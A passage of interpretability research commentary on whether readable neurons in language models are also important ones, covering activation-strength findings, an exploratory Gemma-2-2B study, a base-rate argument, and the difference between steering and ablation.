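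Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Because they compared strong and weak activations of the same neurons, this does not show that neurons with clear descriptions matter more than neurons without them.

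*do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2-2B, selected neurons for which the product of activation and gradient was large. These neurons often had stable roles across prompts, such as tracking an entity, that were not visible in the full set of neurons. The result is tentative because the study took only about 20 hours.

Even if important neurons are usually readable, most readable neurons could be unimportant. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 100,000 neurons are important for some task, and 90 per cent of these are readable, compared with 70 per cent of the rest. Then 900 readable neurons would be important and 69,300 would not, so a readable neuron would have only a 1.3 per cent chance of being important. To test how readability relates to importance, researchers would need to score how well each neuron's description predicts its activation, then compare the scores with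 the damage from removing each neuron, both alone and together with neurons that add similar vectors.

A neuron's outgoing connections may be more informative about its effect than a description of what activates it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary evidence that connections to later parts of a model predict which features will steer its behaviour when artificially activated. But steering measures the effect of turning a feature on, whereas ablating a neuron, even one with strong outgoing connections, changes nothing on texts where it would have been inactive anyway.
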